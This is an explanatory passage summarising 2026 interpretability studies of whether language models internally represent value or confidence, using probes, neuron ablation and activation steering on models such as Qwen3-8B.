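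Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a small network, to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer would be correct. It worked almost as well using fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons. They then set these neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a model with seven billion parameters. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, but only to 74.6% when they zeroed random neurons instead. They also tested factual recall for one of these layers, and it hardly changed.

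The model clearly needs these neurons for reasoning, but perhaps not for their information about value. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Raising or lowering the supposed value and checking whether behaviour changes to match is a more specific test than removing it.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, ran such a test on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a model rewrote paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and received +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the average difference between activations just before and just after the model met the criterion as a direction in the network. Activations along this direction also distinguished "before" from "after" for new criteria,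 and on competition maths problems they were higher when the model was more confident in its answer.

Increasing the activations along this direction made the model more likely to predict that its partial solution would succeed, and less likely to stop and change course. Decreasing them had the opposite effects. The model therefore appears to use an estimate of success to determine whether it continues.

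The model does not seem to use the same quantity to choose between options. Raising the value of one option in a user's list did not make the model pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the model with DPO, each to prefer a particular word. That word had the highest activation of the listed options in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in only 36% afterwards, although the models had learned always to pick it. Jiang and colleagues interpret the direction as the model's confidence in its own course, not the appeal of an option.

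Researchers can sometimes read a quantity from a network without being able to show that it affects the network's choices. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses activations near the end of a model's reasoning to predict how concentrated its action probabilities will be. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true figures, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used length. Attempts to redirect the model's actions by adding a direction to these activations, or by transplanting parts of them from another run, failed. The model may still use the quantity, because the interventions changed only certain layers and directions, and there was no intervention known to work on this model that could serve as a check.
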